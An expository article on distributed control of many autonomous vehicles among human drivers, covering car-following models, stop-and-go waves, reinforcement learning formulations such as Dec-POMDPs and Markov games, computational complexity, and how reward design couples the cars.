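# Distributed control of many autonomous vehicles among human drivers

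## Traffic with human and automated drivers

Mixed traffic is road traffic in which autonomous vehicles (AVs) share the road with cars that people drive. In an AV, software sets the acceleration and sometimes the steering. An AV is controllable for a designer who chooses its software. A rival company's robotaxi is also an AV, but the designer's cars can only react to it. When many controllable AVs share a road, the best move for each depends on what the other AVs and the human drivers between them do. A central computer could try to choose every AV's move, but under distributed control each AV computes its own, with or without messages from other cars. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) prompted much of the interest in the subject by raising the possibility that software in fewer than 5% of the cars might smooth the flow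 for everyone.

The penetration rate is the share of cars on the road that are controllable AVs. It is tiny today. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, as DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). The United States had 298 million registered vehicles in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026). That is roughly one Waymo car for every 75,000 vehicles, or one for every 15,000 if Waymo meets its target. The comparison is crude because robotaxis cluster in a few cities, and what matters is the rate on a particular stretch of road at a particular hour. Ordinary cars with software-adjusted cruise control may well reach 5% of a highway's traffic before robotaxis do.

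### How one driver follows another

On a single lane a driver mostly reacts to the car ahead. Traffic engineers describe this reaction with a car-following model, a formula that turns a car's speed, its gap to the car in front and the difference between their speeds into an acceleration. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a common choice in mixed-traffic research. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, gave it in two lines:

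acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/s)²]

d = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, s is the gap from its front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, and Δv is the rate at which it is closing in on the leader. The quantity d is the gap the driver wants at that moment. The first line sets two tendencies against each other. On an empty road the gap term disappears and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. Behind another car, the gap term grows with the square of d/s, so the driver brakes hard when the actual gap is much shorter than the wanted one. (The original has one more distance parameter, which its inventors set to zero.)

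The other symbols are parameters of the driver and the car. The table gives the values that Treiber and colleagues used for German freeways and those that Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues chose in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) for the simulated human drivers around their AVs. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues ran these simulations to prepare for a test with 100 AVs on a Tennessee highway.

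| Symbol | Meaning | Treiber and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 33.3 m/s (120 km/h) | 35 m/s |
| T | Time gap the driver keeps to the car ahead | 1.6 s | 1.24 s |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| δ | How late the acceleration fades as v nears v₀ | 4 | 4 |
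| s₀ | Gap when standing still | 2 m | 2 m |

With the German values, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 30 metres behind a leader doing 18 m/s, has a wanted gap of 2 + 20 × 1.6 + (20 × 2)/(2√(0.73 × 1.67)), or 2 + 32 + 18.1 = 52.1 metres. The speed term is (20/33.3)⁴ = 0.13 and the gap term is (52.1/30)² = 3.02. The acceleration is therefore 0.73 × (1 − 0.13 − 3.02) = −1.57 m/s², close to the limit of comfortable braking. Most of this braking comes from the small speed difference of 2 m/s. If the leader were also doing 20 m/s, the 18.1-metre term would be zero and the car would brake at only 0.3 m/s², drifting back towards a settled gap of about 36 metres.

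The IDM describes traffic as a whole better than it describes individual drivers. Treiber and colleagues gave every simulated car the same parameters, adjusted only T from road to road, and still reproduced the main congestion patterns in their freeway data, though only qualitatively. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey of the field, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) find that rule-based models of this kind capture important aggregate behaviour but do poorly at reproducing how much individual drivers vary and adapt. Researchers still use the IDM to stand in for human drivers, so the strength of a simulated result depends partly on whether it relies only on the aggregate pattern or also on how individual drivers behave.

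### How small speed changes become stop-and-go waves

Suppose a leader in dense traffic slows by 1 km/h. The gap behind it shrinks while the follower is slowing down. To restore the gap, the follower has to drive briefly at a lower speed than the leader did, so the next driver faces a larger drop in speed. If each driver increased the drop by a tenth, an illustrative figure, 1 km/h would become about 31 km/h by the thirty-sixth follower, enough to stop a line of cars travelling at 30 km/h. Engineers call a line of cars string stable when such disturbances shrink from car to car instead.

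The result is a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow or standing traffic that moves backwards along the road as cars leave at its front and others join at its rear. The IDM parameters give a rough estimate of its speed. A standing car takes up about 7 metres, 5 for the car and 2 for the gap, and each driver pulls away about 1.6 seconds after the one in front. The front of the band therefore moves back 7 metres every 1.6 seconds, or nearly 16 km/h. Treiber and colleagues note that these waves travel upstream at about 15 km/h on real freeways.

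Whether a disturbance grows depends on how densely the cars are packed and on how people drive. In Treiber and colleagues' simulations of a circular road, traffic was stable at low density and unstable at intermediate density. It became stable again only at about 140 vehicles per kilometre, when the cars were almost stationary. In a band of densities just below the unstable range, small disturbances died out but large ones grew. Weaker acceleration, shorter time gaps and later, harder braking all made the traffic less stable.

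Japanese physicists showed the effect with real cars in an experiment published in 2008. They put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 metres round, with no junctions, hills, lane changes or narrowing, and asked the drivers to keep a steady 30 km/h. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (2009), by Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, reports that the cars circulated evenly for roughly ten minutes before a jam formed. The jam then travelled backwards round the ring.

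The first experiment tested only one density on one track, so it could not show where smooth flow gives way to jams. The team repeated it inside a baseball stadium. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) reports 19 sessions on a 314-metre ring with between 10 and 40 identical cars, tracked by a laser scanner. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars and jammed with more than 30. With 28 to 30 cars, both smooth and jammed flow occurred at the same density. The threshold lies between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre, and the first experiment was above it, at about 96. On real expressways, the threshold is about 25 cars per kilometre. The team consider the two figures consistent because expressway traffic moves about three times as fast and needs about three times the headway.

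Density alone did not produce the jams in the stadium experiment. On the first day the drivers were extremely cautious, and the swings in speed did not grow with density, even with 40 cars on the track. Tadaki and colleagues kept only the warm-up runs from that day in their analysis. When Stern and colleagues rebuilt the ring in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on 260 metres, they told their drivers to put "an emphasis on catching up" whenever a gap opened, and waves appeared in every run (a single AV then damped them). The instruction was reasonable, since it was meant to stop the humans from smoothing the waves themselves, but it also made waves more likely. Another limitation is that cars on a small ring go much more slowly than cars on a highway. Szaksz, Molnar and colleagues (2025) get round this with a "virtual ring" on a straight road, where the automated car at the head of a line receives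 the last car's motion by radio and responds as if that car were in front of it.

The ring experiments prove that a jam can form without a bottleneck, but not that most jams do. Treiber and colleagues examined more than 100 traffic breakdowns on German and Dutch freeways and traced all but four to a fixed cause, such as a ramp, a gradient, a closed lane or an accident that drivers slowed to look at. The two findings are compatible because a bottleneck usually starts the congestion, and the instability of car-following then determines whether waves travel upstream from it. An AV upstream can reduce the waves but cannot remove the bottleneck.

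### What an AV senses and controls

*A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy* (Di and Shi, 2020) sorts driving decisions into three levels: operational (pedals and turn signals), tactical (keeping or changing lane) and strategic (the route). The control problem here concerns the first two, which drivers decide from moment to moment, mainly in response to the nearest cars. Route choice spans whole trips and road networks and needs different models.

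The equipment can be modest. The AV in Stern and colleagues' experiment tracked its own speed and measured the gap to the car ahead 30 times a second. It used the change in the gap to compute the speed difference between the two cars, and then the leader's speed. Software controlled the accelerator and brake while a person steered. Jang and colleagues' cars also controlled only their speed, but a central server sent them information about traffic further down the road. Neither kind of car had access to other drivers' intentions. An AV has to infer from motion alone whether the car in the next lane is about to cut in.

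### One AV, many AVs, only AVs

Di and Shi divide the modelling problem into three cases: one autonomous vehicle (AV) among many human drivers, many AVs among many human drivers, and AVs only. They judge the second case the hardest to model, and they found in 2020 that most research had addressed the other two.

When a single AV drives among humans, its designer can treat everyone else as part of the surroundings, to be predicted and responded to. Rahmani and colleagues call this a single-agent method. When all the vehicles are AVs, there are no unknown human reactions, and every car's rule is known if one designer writes all the software or several agree on it. Neither simplification works for many AVs among many humans. An AV that brakes gently changes how the humans behind it drive, which changes the traffic that the next AV meets half a kilometre back. Improving the software also changes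 every AV's surroundings at once, because those surroundings include the other AVs.

The arrangement of the cars also matters, because ten AVs in a row affect traffic differently from ten scattered ones. Ten AVs in a lane of 100 cars can be arranged in about 17 trillion ways. Di and Shi note that car-by-car models work poorly for such varying mixtures, so transport researchers often describe mixed traffic as a fluid with several components, which leaves out how individual cars react to each other. A further practical obstacle, according to Di and Shi, is that the companies running AVs on public roads are unwilling to disclose how they programmed them.

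Results for all-human and all-automated traffic are also an unreliable guide to mixed traffic. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) describes simulations with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% AVs, using the IDM to model human drivers. Full automation raised road capacity, but the gain at partial penetration was relatively small. This doesn't contradict the hope that a few AVs can damp waves, because capacity and smoothness are different measures. But a benefit seen when every vehicle is automated may not grow in proportion to the share of AVs.

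### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Several research communities work on these problems and use different words for the same things. Di and Shi list the equivalents, among them the following:

| Transportation | Control theory | AI | Game theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | System | Environment | Game |
| Car-driver unit | Controller | Agent | Player |
| Vehicle control | Control | Action | Play |
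| Vehicle control law | Control law | Policy | Strategy |
| Control objective | Cost | Reward | Payoff |

The AI terms are the most common in work on many AVs. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.)

The state is everything about the traffic at one moment that affects what happens next, such as the position and speed of every car. An AV sees only part of the state, called its observation. In the simplest controllers, the observation consists of the AV's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Two very different states can produce the same observation, for instance when a jam lies just beyond the car ahead in one but not the other.

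The action is what the agent can choose at each step. In one of Jang and colleagues' two controllers, it was an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². In the other, it was the speed and following-gap settings of the car's existing cruise control. Two simple rules could override the first controller, making the car brake if a collision seemed too near or speed up if the gap grew too long.

The reward is a number that scores each step. Jang and colleagues wanted to save fuel across the whole stream of traffic, so their reward for the first controller fell as the AV and a group of human-driven cars behind it burned more fuel. It also fell with strong acceleration or braking, long gaps and any use of the two override rules. Without a penalty like the one on long gaps, the AV would save the most fuel by stopping and staying there.

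A policy is a rule that maps what a car observes to what it does. The IDM is a policy with six adjustable numbers, and a neural network is a policy with many thousands. Some policies always give the same action for the same observation. Others assign a probability to each action and draw one at random according to those probabilities, which is useful during training because the agent tries actions it otherwise would not.

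Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. The agent drives through a simulation, collects rewards and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. It tries to maximize the return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and γ is the discount factor, above 0 and at most 1. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5% of an immediate one. An AV's action may take hundreds of steps to show its effect on a wave, so the resulting reward is heavily discounted and hard to trace back to that action. Policies are trained in simulation because experiments on open roads are expensive and dangerous, and the simulated humans are usually IDM cars. Jang and colleagues chose IDM parameters under which waves grow, since a policy cannot learn to damp waves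 that never form. The policy is therefore fitted to those simulated drivers, and only a road test can show how well it works among real ones.

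## The control problem and what makes it hard to scale

Di and Shi generalise the single-agent control problem to a designer who controls many AVs at once. N controllable AVs drive along a stretch of road, each from its own initial state, such as a position and a speed. Each must select a sequence of accelerations or steering angles, over a planning horizon from time 0 to time T, that minimises a cost function. The AVs may share one cost function or each have their own. Human drivers and AVs outside the designer's control form the background traffic, which follows its own dynamics. Di and Shi then ask for "a scalable distributed control strategy" for the N cars.

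This problem statement leaves details such as the time horizon and the background dynamics to the designer. A horizon of ten seconds may be enough for a merge, but damping a stop-and-go wave can take minutes. The background dynamics can come from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), recorded driving or a traffic simulator.

Controlling many AVs differs from solving a single-car problem many times because the cars are coupled, meaning that the best action for one depends on the actions of the others. Di and Shi trace this coupling to three sources. Rewards couple the cars when one car's reward depends on what others do, as when every AV is penalized for the fuel that the whole stream of traffic burns. The traffic state couples them because they share a road, so an AV that slows down changes the density and speed that later AVs meet. Constraints couple them because one car's position limits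 where another can go, as when two AVs want the same gap. Any one of these sources is enough to couple the cars. For example, two AVs that are rewarded only for their own driving and are too far apart to collide still affect each other through the human drivers between them.

### One joint cost or many separate ones

When all the AVs work towards one goal, Di and Shi write the problem as a single minimisation:

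choose a₁, a₂, … to minimise J(s₁, a₁; s₂, a₂; …)

subject, for every car i, to

dsᵢ/dt = f(sᵢ, aᵢ)

sᵢ ∈ Sᵢ(s₋ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

aᵢ ∈ Aᵢ(s₋ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the state of car i over the horizon, aᵢ is its sequence of actions, and the subscript −i means "every car except i". J is the joint cost. It might add up, over all the cars and the whole horizon, the squared acceleration and the squared difference from a target speed, so that hard braking by any car raises the one total. The line with f is the physics that turns a car's acceleration into its speed and position. (A further condition, which I leave out of the display, would limit the combination of all the actions.)

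The sets Sᵢ and Aᵢ contain the states and actions allowed for car i, and they depend on the other cars. If each car must keep a gap of at least 2 metres plus the distance it travels in one second, a car doing 20 m/s has to stay at least 22 metres behind its leader, so the leader's position determines the boundary of Sᵢ at each moment. Aᵢ might exclude any acceleration that would leave the car unable to stop in time if the leader braked hard.

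If each AV pursues its own goal, the constraints stay as they are and N minimisations replace the single one:

each car i chooses aᵢ to minimise Jᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ; s₋ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Car i's cost depends on everyone's actions, but car i chooses only its own. It can't calculate that cost without predicting the other cars' choices, which in turn depend on its own.

Di and Shi formulate both problems for driverless traffic, so f depends only on the car's own state and action. In mixed traffic, the designer must add an equation for each human-driven car, such as the IDM. These equations bring the shared traffic state into the problem, because through them one AV's braking affects the costs and constraints of the next AV.

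When each car has its own cost, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no car can lower its cost by changing only its own choice. Suppose two AVs arrive at a merge together and each can go or yield. The costs below are illustrative, and the first car's cost is listed first.

| | Second car goes | Second car yields |
|---|---|---|
| First car goes | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| First car yields | 2, 0 | 4, 4 |

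If the first car goes and the second yields, the first has a penalty of 0 and the second has a penalty of 2. This is an equilibrium because yielding would raise the first car's penalty to 4, and going would raise the second's to 10. The same holds with the roles reversed. Both cars yielding is not an equilibrium, because either could cut its penalty from 4 to 0 by going. In a third equilibrium, each car goes at random with probability 1/3. The expected penalty is then 3.3 per car, or 6.7 in total, compared with a total of 2 when one goes and the other yields.

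A Nash equilibrium can therefore have a far higher total cost than the joint minimum, and the size of the difference depends on the rewards the designer sets. A shared cost doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. If both AVs minimise the total, two joint actions are equally good, and each car has to choose the action that matches the other's. A central planner would announce which one to use. Garrido-Merchán points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) that treating the agents as one decision-maker preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions the agents will select. At a merge, a convention that the car on the ramp yields would settle the choice without any messages.

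Equilibria are much harder to find when the actions unfold over time. Di and Shi judge the continuous-time version, called a differential game, mathematically intractable for a large number of coupled cars, and the studies they review include only a limited number of cars. The sets Sᵢ and Aᵢ add a complication because one car's choice can make another's impossible, in which case the solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium.

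### When the traffic is uncertain

Both formulations are deterministic, and the cooperative one has a central planner that knows every vehicle's state. In mixed traffic, human drivers react with some randomness and each AV observes only its surroundings. Two models from AI and game theory account for this randomness and limited observation.

If the AVs share a goal, the model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by these parts:

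- a set of agents
- a set of states, with a probability that each is the starting state
- a set of actions for each agent
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all the agents' actions
- one reward function, which depends on the state and all the actions and gives the whole team a single number
- a set of observations for each agent
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations from the actions and the state they led to
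- a horizon, a discount factor, or both.

At each step, all the agents act at once, then each receives its own observation and the team receives one reward. A solution is a joint policy made up of one local policy per agent. Each local policy maps its agent's history of observations and actions to that agent's next action. The history helps distinguish states that look the same at one moment. For example, an AV's speeds over the last half-minute can show whether it is entering or leaving a wave. Amato warns that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, although they do well in some simpler problems.

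For AVs with separate goals, Di and Shi use a Markov game, which has the same parts as a Dec-POMDP except that each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ. Each agent seeks a best response, the best policy available to it given the other agents' policies. The policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the rest. In many textbooks, the players of a Markov game observe the full state, but in Di and Shi's version they have private observations, which makes it a partially observable stochastic game. Garrido-Merchán notes that such a game is identical to a Dec-POMDP when all the agents receive the same payoff. The choice between the two models therefore depends on whether the cars share the same goals, not on what they can observe.

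| Formulation | Goals | Knowledge | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-cost problem | One cost for all | Every vehicle's state, no randomness | Lowest joint cost |
| Separate-cost problem | One cost per car | Every vehicle's state, no randomness | Nash equilibrium |
| Dec-POMDP | One reward for all | Each car's own observations, random traffic | Joint policy with the highest expected return |
| Markov game (Di and Shi's version) | One reward per car | Each car's own observations, random traffic | Policies that are best responses to each other |

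Di and Shi consider separate goals more realistic, because different companies will build the cars and each car will have its own passenger to deliver. However, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of the applications it reviews are cooperative. A shared reward is easiest to justify for a single fleet, or for cars whose makers have agreed on a common objective.

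Both models also assume that the transition probabilities, which depend partly on how human drivers behave, stay the same over time. A driver who gradually learns to cut in front of cautious AVs violates this assumption unless the designer adds the driver's learning to the state.

### A formulation from 2026

Liu, Xie and Xiong (2026), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model*, use a Dec-POMDP for a highway on-ramp, where merging cars can slow the main road. The AVs adjust their accelerations in a control zone upstream of the merge. Liu and colleagues divide the road into M equal cells. The state consists of the density and average speed in each cell, plus the position and speed of every AV. Each AV observes its own position and speed and the traffic within range of its sensors and radio, and its policy uses a fixed number of its most recent observations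 and actions. The team reward at each step is

r = w₁ × (ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …) − w₂ × (a₁² + a₂² + …)

where ρⱼ and vⱼ are the density and average speed in cell j, and aᵢ is the acceleration of AV i. Density times speed is flow: 25 vehicles per kilometre at 80 km/h makes 2,000 vehicles an hour. The first sum therefore rewards moving traffic, human-driven cars included, and the second penalises abrupt driving by the AVs. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance.

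This state holds cell averages instead of the positions of individual human-driven cars, so two situations that would develop differently can share a state, and the transition probabilities represent the difference as chance. The formal definition also has a fixed set of agents, although cars constantly enter and leave the control zone. Liu and colleagues handle this turnover by using the same neural network to summarise every AV's history. They ran their experiments in simulation, with about a million recorded steps as training data.

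*Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a Dec-POMDP for robot vehicles at intersections without traffic lights, with a reward for safety and mobility.

### Who computes, and when

Whether the AVs share a goal does not depend on where the computing happens. Under centralised control, one controller observes all the AVs and chooses all their actions, whereas under distributed control each AV computes its own. Decentralised control is distributed control in which the AVs exchange no messages while driving. The AVs can minimise a common cost J under any of these arrangements, since each car can run part of the algorithm. The field uses these terms loosely. For example, Di and Shi describe cooperative AVs as coordinated by a central controller, but add that the control may be centralised or distributed.

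Cars can pass information without sending messages. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, call it indirect communication when one agent's action changes what another observes. An AV that slows early gives the AV behind it evidence of a jam ahead, if the follower's policy uses it. Agents can also coordinate through something they all observe but none controls. In Goldman and Zilberstein's example, two robots agree beforehand to meet at one place if the sun shines and at another if it doesn't. AVs could likewise all lengthen their gaps in rain.

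Central control is limited by which agents it can reach as well as by computing power. In *Control of multi-agent systems*, Piccoli (2023) counts a real-world system as large if it has at least 100 agents, and notes that even a central controller may be unable to control every agent in such a system. In mixed traffic it can't, because people drive some of the cars. Piccoli calls for parsimonious controls, which act on few agents and use minimal information. Limited communication and decentralised computing also require the controls to be simple and to vary little over time.

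Designers can do much of the computing before the cars drive, on a machine with access to everything in the simulation. In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), training may use the full state and all the agents' actions, but each finished policy uses only the information its own car will have on the road. In the standard form, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agent i has a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), the probability of action aᵢ after observation oᵢ. A second function, the critic, is used only during training. It estimates the expected return from the full state and all the agents' actions, and the training algorithm uses those estimates to improve the policies.

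Amato knows of no formal definition of centralized training for decentralized execution (CTDE), but he counts any method that uses information or coordination during learning that the agents will lack during execution. According to Hua and colleagues, most multi-agent learning algorithms follow this pattern, which makes learning more stable. They also note that a central controller can be very expensive, requires the agents to share sensitive information, and can disrupt the whole system if it fails. The risk of failure matters less if training ends before the cars go on the road, because a breakdown of the training computer would then delay an update without stopping any cars.

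### What "scalable" can mean

Researchers use "scalable" for at least four properties, and a method can have one without the others.

Computation while driving has the strictest deadline. An AV that updates its acceleration ten times a second has a tenth of a second for each decision. A formula like the IDM takes the same time however many AVs are on the road, but a central optimiser has to handle them all together. Liu and colleagues note that with model predictive control, which replans over a short horizon at every step, the optimisation problem grows rapidly as AVs join.

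The number of messages depends on which AVs have to communicate. If each of 1,000 AVs in a line sends a separate message to every other, one round takes 999,000 messages. If each exchanges messages only with the AV ahead and the AV behind, a round takes 1,998. With a central server, each AV sends one message and receives one, for a total of 2,000, but the server has to handle all of them.

Training happens before the cars drive, so it can take days, but it gets harder with more cars because the joint state and action spaces that Di and Shi describe grow exponentially with the number of agents. As these spaces grow, recorded data covers a smaller fraction of the possible situations. Liu and colleagues point out that each AV's action may be familiar from the data while the combination of actions is not.

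Finally, the number of AVs on a real road keeps changing. A neural network with inputs for exactly 20 cars can't accept input from a 21st. A shared policy that uses only each AV's own surroundings can run on any number of cars, though it may do badly at densities it wasn't trained on.

A policy built with centralised training and decentralised execution (CTDE) may run quickly and without messages but be impractical to train for 1,000 cars, while a central optimiser may require no training but be too slow to control the cars in real time.

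### Counting joint actions

Suppose 20 AVs can each choose among 5 accelerations: hard braking, gentle braking, none, gentle acceleration and strong acceleration. A car that decides for itself has only those 5 options, but a central controller has 5²⁰ joint actions, or about 95 trillion, at each step. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need more than 26 hours for one step.

A good algorithm need not check every combination, so the count does not prove that the central problem is intractable. For example, if the joint cost is a sum of terms that each depend on only one car's acceleration, an algorithm can find the best joint action with 20 × 5 = 100 evaluations.

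The problem is also manageable when only neighbouring cars are coupled. Suppose the cars drive in a line, and each follower's cost depends on its own acceleration and that of the car ahead. For each of the second car's 5 possible accelerations, the algorithm finds the leader's acceleration that gives the lowest cost and stores the result. It repeats this for each car down the line, adding the stored costs from the car ahead. Each of the 19 neighbouring pairs has 25 combinations, so the algorithm finds the exact optimum in 475 evaluations.

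Goldman and Zilberstein describe an approximate method, developed by Guestrin and colleagues, that uses this kind of structure more generally. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the width of the graph that links interacting agents, not with the number of agents. The width is 1 for a single line of cars but larger when cars in several lanes all affect each other, so the method saves less computation in the second case.

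Symmetry can also reduce the number of joint actions. In *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026), Karabulut and Braun consider 12 interchangeable agents with two actions. Eight agents can take one action and four the other in 495 ways, but if only the number of agents taking each action matters, a single entry in the model replaces all 495. Similarly, 20 interchangeable cars with 5 accelerations have only 10,626 distinct joint actions. Cars in a line are not interchangeable, because the first car's braking can affect all 19 cars behind it, while the last car's braking affects none of the others. Treating cars as interchangeable is more reasonable for AVs close together in dense traffic, where it matters less which of them brakes.

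Controlling the cars can be hard even though each has only 5 options. Each car has to choose the option that fits the other cars' choices, often without knowing what those cars have observed. This lack of shared knowledge causes the worst-case difficulty.

### How hard the worst case is

A decentralised controller needs a policy that covers every history it might encounter, and the number of possible policies grows much faster than the number of joint actions. With two actions and two possible observations, an agent that acts twice has 8 policies, because each policy specifies an opening action and a reply to each observation. An agent that acts three times has 128, and one that acts five times has more than 2 billion. For a single AV with 5 possible accelerations and only 10 distinguishable observations, the number of policies for five steps has 7,767 digits. Karabulut and Braun show that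 if the agents fall into a few interchangeable groups, counting how many agents follow each policy makes the growth polynomial in the number of agents, but doesn't remove the growth with the number of steps.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of two or more agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time exponential in the size of the problem, and "complete" means that the Dec-POMDP is among the hardest problems in that class. So no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP, and Bernstein and colleagues think that any exact algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

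Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles can fill a huge grid, given rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. In the Dec-POMDP, a random process picks two squares of the grid. Each of two agents observes the position of one square, bit by bit, and then chooses a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two squares are the same or adjacent and the tiles break the rules. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. A short Dec-POMDP can therefore encode a very large puzzle. For example, a grid 1,024 squares wide contains more than a million squares but takes only about 40 steps to play.

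A single controller that observes the full state can solve the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process, in time polynomial in the size of its description. If the controller observes only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Adding a second agent with its own observations raises the complexity to NEXP. (Bernstein and colleagues state these results for horizons shorter than the number of states.) A polynomial bound helps little with 20 AVs, however, because a full description lists every joint action, which means 95 trillion entries for each state. The size of the description is a problem for both centralised and decentralised control, and the agents' separate knowledge makes decentralised control harder still.

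Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof that approximating the best solution is in the same complexity class as finding it exactly. They also show that letting the agents communicate does not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they consider. Their model allows messages to have a cost. If all the cars could share every observation instantly and at no cost, the problem would become centralised again.

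All of these results concern the hardest cases. Small errors matter less in traffic than in a tiling puzzle, where one wrong tile ruins the tiling, because an acceleration slightly off the best one usually wastes only a little fuel. The AV in Stern and colleagues' ring experiment damped the waves with a controller that didn't require solving a Dec-POMDP.

Special structure can also make the exact problem easier. Goldman and Zilberstein study problems in which each agent's part of the state depends only on its own actions, its observations depend only on that part, and all the observations together reveal the full state. These problems are NP-complete, which is well below NEXP. Each agent can choose its actions from its latest observation and the time, without its whole history. Some versions in which the agents only have to reach a goal can be solved in polynomial time. Mixed traffic doesn't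 meet the independence condition, because several AVs influence the same human drivers.

For AVs with separate goals, finding an equilibrium is hard even without hidden information. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) studies discounted games in which the players observe the full state and only one acts at a time. Even in these games, it is PPAD-hard to find policies that depend only on the current state and form even an approximate Nash equilibrium. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one in general. This barrier is weaker than the one for Dec-POMDPs, since a fast algorithm for PPAD remains conceivable. Such an algorithm would still not determine which equilibrium the cars should choose when there are several, as at the merge.

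## Coupled rewards and whose interests the cars serve

Before an AV can choose a good action, its designer has to decide whose time, fuel and comfort count in its reward. Di and Shi find that transportation researchers mostly study how AVs affect the whole traffic system, while robotics researchers look for the best policy for the vehicle itself. A policy can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

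### Common, individual and mixed rewards

Let rᵢ be car i's own reward, for example its travel time with a minus sign. The designer can give an AV one of three kinds of reward:

- a common reward, Rᵢ = r₁ + r₂ + …, which is the same number for every AV
- an individual reward, Rᵢ = rᵢ
- a mixed reward, Rᵢ = rᵢ + β × (the sum of the other cars' rewards), with β between 0 and 1.

Setting β to 0 gives the individual reward, and setting it to 1 gives the common reward. "Selfish" and "cooperative" are shorthand for these settings. The sums can include or exclude human-driven cars.

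A common reward couples the AVs directly, because a delay to any car counted in the sum lowers every AV's reward. With individual rewards, only the shared traffic state and the constraints couple the AVs. A mixed reward couples them in both ways, and β sets the strength of the direct coupling.

Suppose an AV approaching dense traffic can brake early. This costs it 3 seconds but smooths the flow enough to save each of 20 followers 1 second. Braking changes its reward by

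−3 + 20β

A selfish AV (β = 0) would lose 3 seconds by braking, so it doesn't brake. A fully cooperative AV (β = 1) gains 17 and brakes. A partly cooperative AV brakes only if β is above 3/20, or 0.15, so an AV with β = 0.1 behaves like the selfish one and an AV with β = 0.2 behaves like the fully cooperative one. The threshold rises when fewer cars follow. With 5 followers it is 0.6, and with 2 followers even a fully cooperative AV should not brake, since the group would lose a second overall.

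Small changes in the formula can change how the AV drives. If the designer uses the average of the other cars' rewards instead of their sum, braking changes the AV's reward by −3 + β, which is negative for every β up to 1. The AV then never brakes, although braking would save the group 17 seconds.

AVs that share a reward still have to coordinate. If one AV is close behind another and either could smooth the flow alone by braking early, each should brake only if the other does not.

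Selfish cars can all end up worse off. If the 21 cars took turns at the front over 21 trips and always braked, each would lose 3 seconds once and gain 1 second 20 times. On any single trip, though, the front car does better by not braking. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) describe driving as a series of such social dilemmas, in which an individual's short-term interest conflicts with the group's longer-term interest.

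### Credit assignment

A common reward can express the right goal and still be very hard to learn from. The learning algorithm has to solve the credit assignment problem, which means working out which of a car's actions raised the reward when the reward mixes the effects of many cars acting at once.

Suppose the braking AV is on a road with 300 cars and its reward is the negative of their average travel time. Braking saves 17 seconds in total, which lowers the average by less than 0.06 seconds. If each car's travel time varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the average has a standard deviation of about 1.2 seconds, or 20 times the effect. The algorithm would need roughly 3,300 runs with the braking and 3,300 without it before the benefit reached two standard errors. Using the total instead of the average doesn't help, because it multiplies both the effect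 and the noise by 300. The average is likely to vary more in real traffic, because one wave delays many cars together.

The AV's own travel time is a much clearer signal. About 360 runs of each kind would be enough to detect the 3-second loss, but the AV would learn from them not to brake.

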